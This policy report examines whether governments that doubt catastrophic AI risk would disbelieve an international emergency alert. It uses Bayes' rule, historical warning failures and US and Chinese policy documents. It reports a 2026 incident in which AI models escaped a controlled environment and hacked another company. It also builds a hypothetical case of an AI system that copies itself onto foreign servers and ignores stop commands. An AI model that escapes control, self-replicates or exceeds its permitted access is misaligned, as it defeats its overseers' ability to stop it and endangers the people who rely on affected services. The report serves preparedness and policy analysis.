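# National differences in perceived catastrophic risk from AI, and whether they would make governments disbelieve an emergency alert

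## The question and the terms it needs

Governments differ in how much they say about the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, and in which catastrophe they mean. One country's AI systems can do harm in another, so it matters whether a government that does not take the danger seriously would believe an urgent warning from one that does.

Suppose a company in one country finds that an AI system it built no longer obeys its engineers. The system has copied itself onto rented servers in a second country, where it keeps running, and the engineers cannot stop it remotely. The first government calls the second, names the data centres, and asks for a shutdown within hours. The same data centres serve banks and a hospital network. The second government's technicians examine the traffic and see nothing they consider unusual.

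Part of this has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, revealed that its models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company without human direction, as the Washington Examiner reported in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. In the imagined case, the incident also crosses a national border and one government makes a request of another. There may soon be a channel for such a request, since the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set one up for AI incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

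What the second government does will depend partly on whether it thinks the reported event can happen at all. If its advisers believe that AI systems stop when their operators stop running them, they will look for a more ordinary explanation, such as a misread log, malware or a trick. If they regard escape as a known hazard, they will hear the same phone call as a report of something they half expected. A low starting estimate of the event's probability clearly weakens a warning, and the size of the effect can be calculated.

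Some warnings depend much less on the recipient's outlook. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. A government that receives such a report may doubt the laboratory, but not the existence of smallpox. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) adapt that rule to AI. Three events call for an international response before anyone has confirmed harm: a model helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control. They argue that waiting is wrong where the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage.

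All three conditions hold in the case above. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that escalation has to come early enough for containment to work. An alert sent that early arrives before there is much damage to inspect, so the recipient has to rely on its general view of the technology.

Those general views vary a good deal. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a 2026 briefing from the Federation of American Scientists, sorts opinion into people who think AI is mostly hype, people who think it is a powerful but normal technology, and people who expect systems more capable than humans. On AI-assisted cyberattacks, the first group thinks the concern is overrated, the second expects defences to spread and manage the threat over a couple of decades, and the third wants a revolutionary change in regulation. The briefing does not estimate how many people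 are in each group, and it was written for American policymakers, so it is not evidence that these views differ by country. It does show how people can hear the same facts and be alarmed to different degrees.

### Who warns whom

In this report, an emergency alert is an urgent message in which one government tells others that a specific dangerous AI event is under way and asks them to act. The sender is the government that issues the alert, and a recipient is any government that must decide whether to believe it.

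An emergency alert is narrower than an incident report. California's SB 53, for instance, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports go from a company to its own authorities. An emergency alert is also narrower than an "alert" as Gomez and colleagues use the word. They use it for the milder outcome in their scheme, where an incident merits shared information or technical help, and use "escalate" for events that need international coordination.

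A sender would have little guidance on when to issue an alert. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments lack a common framework for analysing such incidents and that no clear thresholds exist for when one should trigger an emergency response. The recipient would also have no agreed standard by which to call the alert premature.

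Most of the companies that build the strongest models are American or Chinese, so other governments would usually be the recipients of an emergency alert. Many of them belong to the Global South, meaning the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. India is one of these countries, but it gets separate treatment here because it hosted the 2026 AI Impact Summit and has its own AI policy to examine. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, makes a similar distinction when he writes of "India and the Global South" in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

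Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition and have based theirs on the computing power used in training. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, while the European Union's AI Act presumes that models above 10^25 pose a "systemic risk". These fixed thresholds can become outdated. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for AI companies, wrote its rules for some 5 to 15 companies but expected the European threshold to cover hundreds of models within a few years.

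### How bad is catastrophic?

In this report, catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of essential services, up to human extinction. Officials do not all use the term this way, so some apparent disagreement about AI may come from different definitions.

The lowest legal threshold for catastrophic AI risk is in SB 53. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A bad train crash can cause that many casualties. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress proposed after the OpenAI incident, would set lower thresholds for a government shutdown order. Its possible triggers include ten deaths or $100 million in economic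 damage, according to a news account posted by the office of Ted Lieu, one of the two sponsors.

*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, classifies crises by the response they require from the state. An emergency needs a local response and a disaster a regional one. A catastrophe needs the highest level of state response and at first cannot be managed. An existential event overwhelms every state and ends in the irreversible collapse of civilisation or in extinction. CNAS complains that people use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, which matters when comparing countries. A Californian regulator who calls AI a catastrophic risk may be thinking of 51 casualties, while a foreign minister who calls AI catastrophe far-fetched may be thinking of the end of humanity, so the two could disagree in public and still agree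 on the probability of each outcome.

Officials also put different causes under the same heading. One is misuse, where a person uses an AI system to cause harm, such as by making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Another is loss of control, where the system acts in ways that nobody in charge of it wants. The Commission's chapter has separate entries for weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TC260, China's main cybersecurity standards body, recognises both weapons misuse and loss of control in its safety framework, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

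Extinction is a different kind of category because it is an outcome, which either misuse or loss of control might in principle cause. This matters when reading official statements and polls, because an emergency alert will report something earlier and smaller than extinction. A government that thinks extinction absurd can still believe, without contradiction, that an AI system is out of control in a data centre.

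Misuse alerts should be the easiest to believe. CNAS notes that many catastrophic AI risks are variants of dangers that the US government already ranks high, such as biological attack or financial meltdown. Health and cyber agencies in other countries also know how to read a warning about a pathogen or an intrusion. Governments have no such experience with loss of control. Some cases fall between the two. One of SB 53's routes to catastrophe, for example, is a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision. A recipient could believe that an attack is happening but not that a model is acting without supervision, and so look for human hackers while leaving the servers on.

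### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop it. This is close to the European wording, in which humans lose the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

Other definitions are much stricter or much looser. Bengio and colleagues consider control lost only when a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) collects competing definitions. A statement that scientists signed in Shanghai in 2025 includes catastrophic and existential danger in its definition. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", if one reads its clauses separately, and that would include a chatbot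 that swears at a customer. One AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public sources might reveal such events, called the term "poorly defined to date". "Loss of control" also has other meanings in other fields. In aviation it can mean an aircraft leaving its flight path, and in American cybersecurity guidance it can mean someone gaining unauthorised access to personal data. An official who works in one of those fields may well be the first to read an emergency alert.

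The strictest definitions of loss of control fit an emergency alert badly, because if regaining control were impossible, there would be no point in asking anyone to switch off a server. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control ends in extinction. The bounded degree is the useful one for an alert. The case of the copied system belongs there, or would if the recipient did nothing. Slow forms of the problem, in which people hand over so many decisions that they are no longer in control, are excluded because they involve no specific event to report.

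Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions will lead to "crying wolf", with governments raising the alarm over deviations until listeners dismiss the whole idea as speculative. They offer no measurements to support this, but disbelief could plausibly grow this way, even in a government that began with an open mind.

Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. Some find loss of control implausible, because they think systems will never have the necessary abilities or monitoring will catch them, while others think human extinction is possible. A sceptical government can therefore cite respectable scientists. After July 2026 it would have trouble maintaining that no AI system can break out of a controlled environment. It is more likely to doubt that an escaped system could do enough harm to justify shutting down a hospital network.

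### Disbelief and other reasons to refuse

Disbelief means judging that the reported event is not happening or is far smaller than reported. A recipient can turn down a request without disbelieving the report.

Whatever it thinks of AI, the recipient government may suspect that a rival sent the alert to cripple its cloud industry or to learn how fast it can shut down its data centres. It may believe every word and still decide that a shutdown would do too much harm, because the outage would certainly hurt patients while the AI system only might. Or it may refuse on grounds of sovereignty, since letting a foreign government decide which of its servers run would set a precedent it could regret.

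These reasons for refusing are hard to tell apart from outside, partly because governments may give one reason while acting on another. "We are not yet convinced" is more polite than "we think you are lying", and it commits a government to less than "we accept the danger and will run it". One rough test is to ask what would change the government's answer. Better technical evidence should persuade a recipient that doubts the danger, while one that suspects the sender may want the same evidence from somebody else. An offer to shut down one building instead of six might persuade a recipient that objects to the cost, and an invitation to investigate jointly might persuade one concerned about sovereignty.

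National differences in perceived risk bear most directly on disbelief, and this report examines only disbelief. Suspicion of the sender's motives matters where someone could mistake it for disbelief, or where it makes governments give the sender's evidence less weight.

### Three links

The hypothesis that national differences in perceived risk would make some governments disbelieve an emergency alert is really a chain of claims:

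1. Governments differ in how probable they think catastrophic events involving AI are.
2. What a government says in public reveals what it thinks.
3. What it thinks governs how it responds when an alert arrives.

Each can be false while the others are true. Governments might speak very differently in public but privately hold much the same view, for example that loss of control is unlikely but worth a contingency plan. A government might believe in the danger and play it down to attract investment, or doubt it and play it up to justify controls on a competitor. In either case, some governments could still disbelieve an alert, but nobody could have predicted which ones from their speeches. Belief might also have little effect on what a government does when an alert arrives. A sceptical government may switch the servers off anyway because an hour's outage would do little harm, or because it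 does not want to offend the ally that sent the alert.

Evidence on whether governments perceive the risk differently comes mainly from their own documents and the declarations they have signed together. Surveys provide indirect evidence, since they measure the views of the public and experts, who influence governments. Official documents show a difference in belief only if governments' public statements reflect what they believe, which the documents alone cannot establish. Comparing statements with conduct is a better check, and governments' reactions to the AI warnings of 2026 allow some comparison. Those reactions also show whether governments that had sounded sceptical reacted differently from the rest, although a public warning does not require a particular recipient to respond by a particular hour.

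The closest evidence on the claim that belief governs response is older and comes from other fields. It consists of cases in which governments received alerts about other dangers and disbelieved them, and of experiments and exercises on how people treat warnings. The past cases involve real governments under real pressure, but there are few of them, and historians study them knowing how each one ended. Experiments can vary one thing at a time, but their participants usually don't run governments.

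## How a prior belief changes the weight of a warning

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, requires even an open-minded and well-informed recipient to give an unexpected warning less weight. A separate rule, based on the consequences of acting or not acting, determines what the recipient should do given the resulting belief.

### The arithmetic

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 in 100 is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The prior is how probable the recipient thought the event was before the alert arrived. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the alert is if the event is real than if it is not. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which the recipient should hold after hearing the alert:

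posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Jack Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* describes how analysts at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried the rule on warnings of war. Suppose a foreign power moves troops to a border, and an analyst thinks this is twice as likely to happen if war is coming as it is otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the analyst's odds of war double, whatever they were before.

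The decision to act on a warning depends on the cost of acting as well as the probability that the danger is real. The cost-loss rule, which is common in weather forecasting, accounts for both. Taking a precaution costs C whether or not the danger is real. Doing nothing costs the loss L only if the danger is real, so its expected cost is p × L, where p is the probability of the danger. Acting therefore has the lower expected cost when p is greater than C/L, the action threshold.

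Suppose an alert has a likelihood ratio of 50, for instance because the sender issues it in half of the cases where a system is out of control and in 1 of every 100 where it isn't. Shutting down the servers causes a loss of 1 unit and averts a loss of 100 if the system is out of control, so a shutdown is worthwhile when the probability of that is above 1%. A worried recipient has a prior of 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. The alert raises the odds to 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%, so this recipient shuts the servers down. A sceptical recipient has a prior of 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999. The same alert raises the odds to 50 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.5%, so this recipient leaves the servers running and would act only on an alert with a likelihood ratio above 101.

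The sceptical recipient has taken the warning into account and now thinks the event about fifty times as probable as before, but doing nothing is still the right choice by its own estimates.

These numbers are illustrative, and a prior of 1 in 100 may look far too high for a particular data centre on a particular afternoon. But false warnings from foreign governments are also very rare, and the result depends only on how likely a true warning is compared with a false one. A recipient can therefore skip the full calculation and estimate what fraction of calls like this one would turn out to be true. The worried recipient would say about one in three, and the sceptical recipient about one in two hundred.

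No evidence, not even log files or a confession from the developer, could persuade a recipient whose prior is exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised keeping a little probability even for the moon being made of green cheese, since otherwise you would remain unconvinced if astronauts brought back samples of the cheese. Ministers rarely claim that anything has a probability of zero, but leaving a possibility off the list of explanations has the same effect and is much easier to do by accident.

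### When the cost matters more than the prior

If the loss is 100 units, the worried and the sceptical recipient make different decisions only when acting costs between about 0.5 and 34 units. Below that range both act, and above it both refuse. So national differences in perceived risk should matter least for requests that cost very little, such as putting engineers on standby, and for those that cost a great deal.

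Recipients can also doubt the size of the loss, which is another form of disbelief. A government might accept the 34% probability but think that an escaped system could do only 2 units of harm. Its threshold for acting would then be 50%, so it would refuse.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) applies both rules to the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, in December 1941. American listening stations had picked up no radio signals from the Japanese aircraft carriers since 26 November. Blum and Paté-Cornell asked when an analyst who updated her estimates after every twelve hours of continued silence should have warned of an attack on Oahu. They rated an attack on Manila Bay in the Philippines as much more likely, and even on 6 December they estimated only a 2.5% chance of an attack on Oahu within a week.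 Their analysis still gave 2 December as the best date for an Oahu alert, because they set the cost of the alert at one hundred-thousandth of the loss from a surprise attack.

The result depends heavily on that cost ratio, which is their own guess. They found almost no record of how American commanders weighed an alert against an attack, so their calculation can't show that anyone was negligent. It does show that a government can reasonably act on a warning it thinks is probably wrong.

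### What brings the two recipients together

Independent confirmation has the largest effect. If a second government detects the same system with its own instruments, the recipient can multiply the two likelihood ratios. An ally that only forwards the sender's message adds almost nothing, so Blum and Paté-Cornell treat sources that depend on each other as a single source. They also account for the chance that a listening post isn't working. They rate the two US Navy stations following the Japanese fleet 70% and 90% likely to be reliable, which leaves a 3% chance that neither was and that the silence meant nothing.

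Reducing false alarms matters more than catching every real event. A sender that caught every real loss of control but raised a false alarm in 1 of every 100 quiet cases would have a likelihood ratio of only 100, just short of the 101 the sceptical recipient needs. Data that the recipient can check for itself help by letting it rule out a misread log or a hoax. A less demanding request lowers the threshold for acting without changing the recipient's belief.

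| Situation | Worried recipient's belief | Sceptical recipient's belief | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| One alert, likelihood ratio 50 | 34% | 0.5% | 1% |
| A second, independent alert of the same strength | 96% | 20% | 1% |
| One alert, with false alarms in 1 of 500 quiet cases instead of 1 of 100 | 72% | 2.4% | 1% |
| One alert, with acting at 0.4 units instead of 1 | 34% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

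In each of the last three rows the sceptical recipient acts, although its prior has not changed.

A check can mislead if a real event would pass it. In 1941 American analysts reported "nothing to indicate Fleet out of home waters", but a fleet on a secret raid would have kept radio silence. The recipient's technicians face the same problem when they examine the traffic in their data centres and see nothing unusual. Suppose they would miss a real escaped system 60% of the time, while healthy servers look normal 95% of the time. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.63, which lowers the worried recipient's probability only from 34% to 24%, still far above the threshold.

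It is hard for a sender to keep a record of accurate warnings. Betts (1978) reports in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility after an attack that the Israeli command thought likely in May 1973 failed to come. He then could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. Betts also cites the historian Avi Shlaim, who points out that if an attacker gives up because a warning has spoiled the surprise, the warning looks mistaken. An AI alert has the same weakness. If the recipient shuts the servers down in time, there will be no damage to prove that the danger was real, so someone should preserve the disks as evidence.

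Suspicion of the sender's motive lowers the likelihood ratio. Suppose the recipient thinks a rival would send such an alert in 1 of every 10 cases where there is no emergency, to disrupt the recipient's cloud industry. The ratio then drops from 50 to 5. The worried recipient still puts the probability of a real emergency at nearly 5% and acts, while the sceptical recipient puts it at 0.05%. A government can therefore distrust the sender a good deal and still act on the alert, if it already thought the event plausible.

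### Extinction someday, or a loose system now

A government can dismiss the risk of extinction and still believe that a system is out of control. Extinction would also require that people fail to contain the system and that it be capable of killing everyone. A government might even think extinction unlikely because it expects governments to switch off dangerous systems in time, which would be a reason to take alerts seriously.

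The prior that belongs in Bayes' rule is the one for the event that the alert describes. A recipient who substitutes its opinion about extinction is making a mistake, and a sender can encourage the mistake by its choice of words. Here is a dramatic wording of the alert in the imagined case:

> An advanced AI system has escaped human control and is active on your territory. It poses a catastrophic and possibly existential threat. Shut down all affected data centres immediately.

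And a plain one:

> Since 04:10 a program built by a company in our country has been running without permission on 212 rented servers at the two addresses below. It ignores stop commands and copies itself to new machines. No person is directing it, so closing accounts will not stop it. The attached logs will help your engineers find it. Please disconnect those servers by 10:00 and keep their disks.

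An official who thinks talk of extinction is science fiction can reject a dramatically worded alert by its second sentence. To accept a plainly worded one, he only needs to believe that a program is running where it shouldn't be. That problem is familiar to network administrators, and he can check whether it is happening. Even if he suspects human hackers, disconnecting the servers is still sensible.

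The plain wording has a drawback too, because it leaves out how much harm the sender expects. The recipient may therefore underestimate the loss and decide that the matter can wait until Monday. A good alert would probably add a one-sentence forecast of what the system could do to particular targets by then.

People can also interpret ordinary words according to the dangers they already have in mind. In November 1941 Washington told General Short, the army commander in Hawaii, to expect "hostile action" at any moment, meaning an attack from outside. Short took it to mean sabotage. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis, 1968) attributes the error to the different concerns of sender and receiver. Short was worried about sabotage, and Washington wrongly assumed that he had seen the decoded Japanese messages. Jervis adds that people who have spent a long time on a decision tend to think their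 message about it is clear. Officials who have been up all night with an AI company's engineers would be prone to the same mistake. The plain wording therefore states explicitly that no person is directing the program.

### Why recipients miss warnings

Scholars of intelligence have studied failed warnings mostly through surprise attacks. In the best-known study, *Pearl Harbor*, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter found that evidence of the coming attack was scattered among several agencies and mixed with signals that pointed towards a Japanese advance to the south or into Siberia. The book's foreword attributes the failure to "a poverty of expectations". Officials dwelt on a few dangers because they were familiar, even if they weren't likely.

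Jervis generalised the point, arguing that decision-makers fit incoming information into the theories they already hold, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident in the theory. He cites an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who gave people brief glimpses of playing cards with the colours reversed, such as red spades. People took longer to recognise these cards than normal ones, and at first often mistook them for normal ones. Once they had correctly identified one red spade, they recognised later ones much more easily. It is far from certain that governments behave like these subjects, but if they do, the OpenAI breakout of July 2026 may have done more to prepare them for an alert than years of argument about the future.

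Jervis also distinguishes three ways an actor can lack a concept. The actor may not have the concept, may know of it but think nothing real corresponds to it, or may accept that such things exist but not that the present case is one. British and French leaders in the 1930s, for example, knew that leaders like Napoleon had existed but did not think Hitler was another. Jervis expects actors without the concept to need the most mental reorganisation, and those who only fail to recognise the present case to need the least. A government that accepts that AI systems can escape, but doubts that this one has, would therefore be the easiest of the three to persuade.

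Zlotnick describes how a warning can fail even when an analyst listens to it. When a large state threatens a small neighbour, an analyst who doubts that it will invade comes to believe that it is applying extreme pressure just short of war. If troops then move to the border, extreme pressure explains the movement almost as well as a planned invasion does, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds of invasion barely change. Similarly, an official who has decided that human hackers, rather than an escaped AI model, are responsible for an incident will find that hackers also explain strange traffic, stolen passwords and copied files. Only evidence that hackers would be unlikely to produce, such as the developer's own records of the model planning its escape, can change the official's mind.

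Scholars disagree about how much recipients are to blame when warnings fail. Betts mostly blames leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. In *Warning about War* (2019), Meyer, De Franco and Otto studied how three states and three international organisations received warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. They conclude instead that a warning's success depends on the kind of conflict, the political context and the relations between source and recipient. According to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), Meyer began by asking whether earlier writers had overrated the warnings and underrated how hard it is to know whom to believe.

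In terms of Bayes' rule, Betts is closer to blaming the recipient's prior, while Meyer, De Franco and Otto pay more attention to what makes a warning's likelihood ratio high or low. Their view is useful for AI alerts because an alert may fail when the sender supplies weak evidence through a channel nobody trusts, yet people will be tempted to conclude that the recipient had never taken AI risk seriously.

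### Prudence or bias

Bayes' rule requires people to interpret new signals partly in light of what they already believe. Betts repeats a story about a retired British Foreign Office researcher who had served from 1903 to 1950. He said that worriers came to him every year with predictions of war, that he denied them each time, and that "I was only wrong twice." He was right in almost every year but wrong on the two occasions that mattered most. Jervis points out that scientists who revised their theories after every odd observation would get nowhere, even though the astronomer Lalande missed the chance to discover Neptune in 1795 by discounting one. Jervis also thinks that Churchill, who was right about Hitler, fitted the evidence to his expectations in much the same way as Chamberlain, who was wrong. So when the recipient of a warning misjudges it, that is weak evidence that the recipient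 reasoned badly.

Bias begins when the recipient uses its prior twice. Zlotnick notes that an analyst who thought Moscow would never be so foolish as to ship missiles to Cuba also doubted the refugees who claimed to have seen them. Some of this doubt is legitimate, since a source that reports something improbable is more likely than usual to be mistaken. But the low prior already accounts for the improbability. If the sceptical recipient also cuts the likelihood ratio from 50 to 5 because the story sounds far-fetched, it puts the probability of the event at 0.05%, when its prior and the original ratio justified 0.5%.

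A government's response to a warning would help show whether its scepticism is prudent or biased. A prudent sceptic responds in proportion to the evidence. Even if weak evidence doesn't persuade it to shut down the servers, it will ask for the logs and wake its engineers, while a biased sceptic will change nothing. A prudent sceptic also gives equal weight to equally good evidence on both sides, so it would not accept an all-clear from a source whose alarm it had rejected. Jervis suggests looking for convenient clusters of beliefs that have no logical connection. A government that decides within an hour that the danger is unreal, the shutdown would be ruinous and the sender is dishonest may have reached its conclusion before weighing the evidence.

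His most practical suggestion is that decision-makers write down in advance what evidence would count against their theories. The CIA did something similar in 1969, when six of its analysts estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would attack China that September. Fisk reports in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* that their first answers ran from 20% to 85%, and that each accused others of overlooking crucial facts. The experimenters then had them list the relevant events every week and say how probable each event was if war was coming and if it wasn't. This showed why they disagreed. For example, one analyst treated the Soviet premier's visit to Beijing as irrelevant, while another saw it as a strong sign that there would be no war.

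No attack came. For five of the six, the odds calculated from these judgments had stayed below their intuitive estimates, and so were closer to the truth. Fisk values the method as a kind of bookkeeping and doesn't claim that it forecasts better in general. For AI alerts, his starting figures may matter as much as the method, because the six worked in one agency, yet their starting odds differed by a factor of about 23. A government receiving an alert may likewise have no single prior, so how it weighs the alert may depend on which official takes the call.

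Probably few governments have written down what would convince them that an AI system is out of control. Without such a record, outsiders can seldom tell whether a government that rejects a single warning is being prudent or biased. The same is true of the governments that doubted American warnings about Ukraine in 2022.

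## What the United States and China say in their own documents

Chinese national documents have explicitly described the danger of losing control of AI since 2024. American companies build the strongest models, but the American president's documents deal mainly with hackers, weapons and foreign rivals. In the United States, loss of control comes up mostly in letters and bills from members of Congress and in state law.

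### The White House

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told world leaders at a summit in Paris that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. In a passage that Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris* reproduces, he also accused hostile foreign governments of using AI to rewrite history, watch users and censor speech, and of stealing it to strengthen their armed forces and spy agencies. These harms all come from people's use of AI, and his list did not include an AI system acting against its operators' wishes.

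The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* followed in July. Most of it is about building AI faster, but one passage lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons as "novel national security risks" that the most powerful systems may soon pose. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is responsible for testing for these risks. The plan presents American models as a likely preview of what adversaries would soon have, so testing them at home would help the government prepare for attacks from abroad. It also told officials to delete references to misinformation and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risk.

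America's AI Action Plan addresses loss of control only indirectly. It acknowledges that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. People who fear losing control of AI start from the same observation, but the plan treats it as an obstacle to using AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It proposes a military research programme on interpretability, robustness and "AI control", meaning ways to keep a system within limits even if its training has not made it trustworthy. It also asks agencies to add AI failures to their procedures for cyber incidents and to equip response teams with portable kits. If agencies do this, an American official who received an emergency alert about a runaway system would have a procedure for handling it, even if nobody had told him to expect one.

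In 2026 the White House moved towards testing models before release. Trump planned to sign a broad order on 21 May but put it off because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

The order he signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, deals almost entirely with computer break-ins. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. Taking part is voluntary, and one clause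 rules out using the order to create compulsory licences. The Treasury Secretary must set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and gets them patched, and the Attorney General must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) called this a notable shift for an administration that had championed "a nearly hands-off approach", and pointed to the central roles it gave the NSA and the Treasury. The Treasury's task is software security, though, and the order gives its secretary no duties concerning AI systems that act on their own. Neither biological weapons nor loss of control appears in the order. The NSA's tests might still catch part of the loss-of-control risk, because they measure hacking skills, which a model usually needs to break out of a secure environment.

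The House Republican Policy Committee's briefing sheet on the order (2026) comes closer, with a warning that models can "carry out complex cyber operations with minimal human input". It doesn't specify whether any human wanted the operation, which is what distinguishes an automated cyberattack from loss of control.

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists protections against unintended system access among the commitments, and also reports Trump's plan for a ten-person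 oversight board. "Unintended access" could mean a model reaching computers its operators never meant it to reach, or a hacker getting in.

After that meeting Vance complained of "doomerism" and dismissed the fear of Skynet, the machine in the *Terminator* films that seizes nuclear weapons and sends out killer robots. He also warned that frontier models already pose significant cybersecurity risks, as IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reports. These views are compatible, and an official who held both might well reject an alert worded dramatically but accept the same alert worded plainly.

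### Congress and the states

Some members of Congress write about loss of control directly. In September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on strategic competition with China, wrote to the heads of three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. "Neither the US nor China wins if humans lose control of this technology," he wrote, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026). He asked whether they were developing systems that could improve themselves, whether they had "kill switches" that would work if humans lost control, whether they tested models on computers cut off from the internet, and whether they would admit independent inspectors. The companies had already missed a 22 September deadline to answer his request that they slow down development.

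Khanna also wrote to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, asking for two formal assessments, one of America's ability to respond if someone lost control of an advanced AI system and one of how well Xi Jinping and the Chinese Communist Party understand catastrophic AI risks. On 23 September, a congressional hearing had examined whether the United States and China could make a binding, enforceable and verifiable agreement on such risks. On 18 September, 26 House Democrats had urged the government to pursue AI diplomacy with China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026).

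Other lawmakers think of AI danger chiefly as the danger of falling behind. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that at a hearing in June, members of both parties stressed keeping America's lead. In November John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs Khanna's committee, and a fellow chairman issued a report titled *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The committee's two most senior members therefore put different dangers first when looking at the same Chinese companies. The division doesn't follow party lines exactly, since Josh Hawley, who co-sponsored the Senate bill that covers systems deviating from their operators' rules, is a Republican.

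State law goes further than anything the White House has issued. California's SB 53 lists a model evading its developer's or user's control as one way a catastrophe could happen, and it makes reporting mandatory. The 2025 federal plan recommends keeping federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" rules, but it also promises not to interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation.

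A foreign government could draw several conclusions from these documents about whether Washington would believe an alert. Khanna and the California legislature have accepted in writing that AI systems can escape control. The president's orders do not contradict this, but they prepare the government for human attackers who use AI.

### China's frameworks and speeches

The fullest official descriptions of loss of control come from China. In September 2024 the standards body TC260 released an AI safety framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The framework says nobody can rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and so competes with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces how later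 texts built on this one.

A second version, from September 2025, added that the scenario might begin with a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in an AI system's intelligence, after which the system would start to acquire resources and copy itself. Such a leap would give officials little time to wait for gradual signs of trouble. The second version also added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", so the framework now tells people to prevent loss of control as well as listing it as a risk. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development, and referred to "AI breaking loose". Both versions are guidance, without the force of law.

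In May 2026 the regulator and other bodies issued joint guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with much less supervision than a chatbot. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as one of four security risks, along with data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. The phrase seems closer to what Stix and colleagues call deviation, in which an agent misbehaves in ordinary use, than to a power-seeking machine. But under the guidelines, developers should become better at discovering, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and responding to an emergency alert would involve the same things on a larger scale. The guidelines also leave the final decision with the user.

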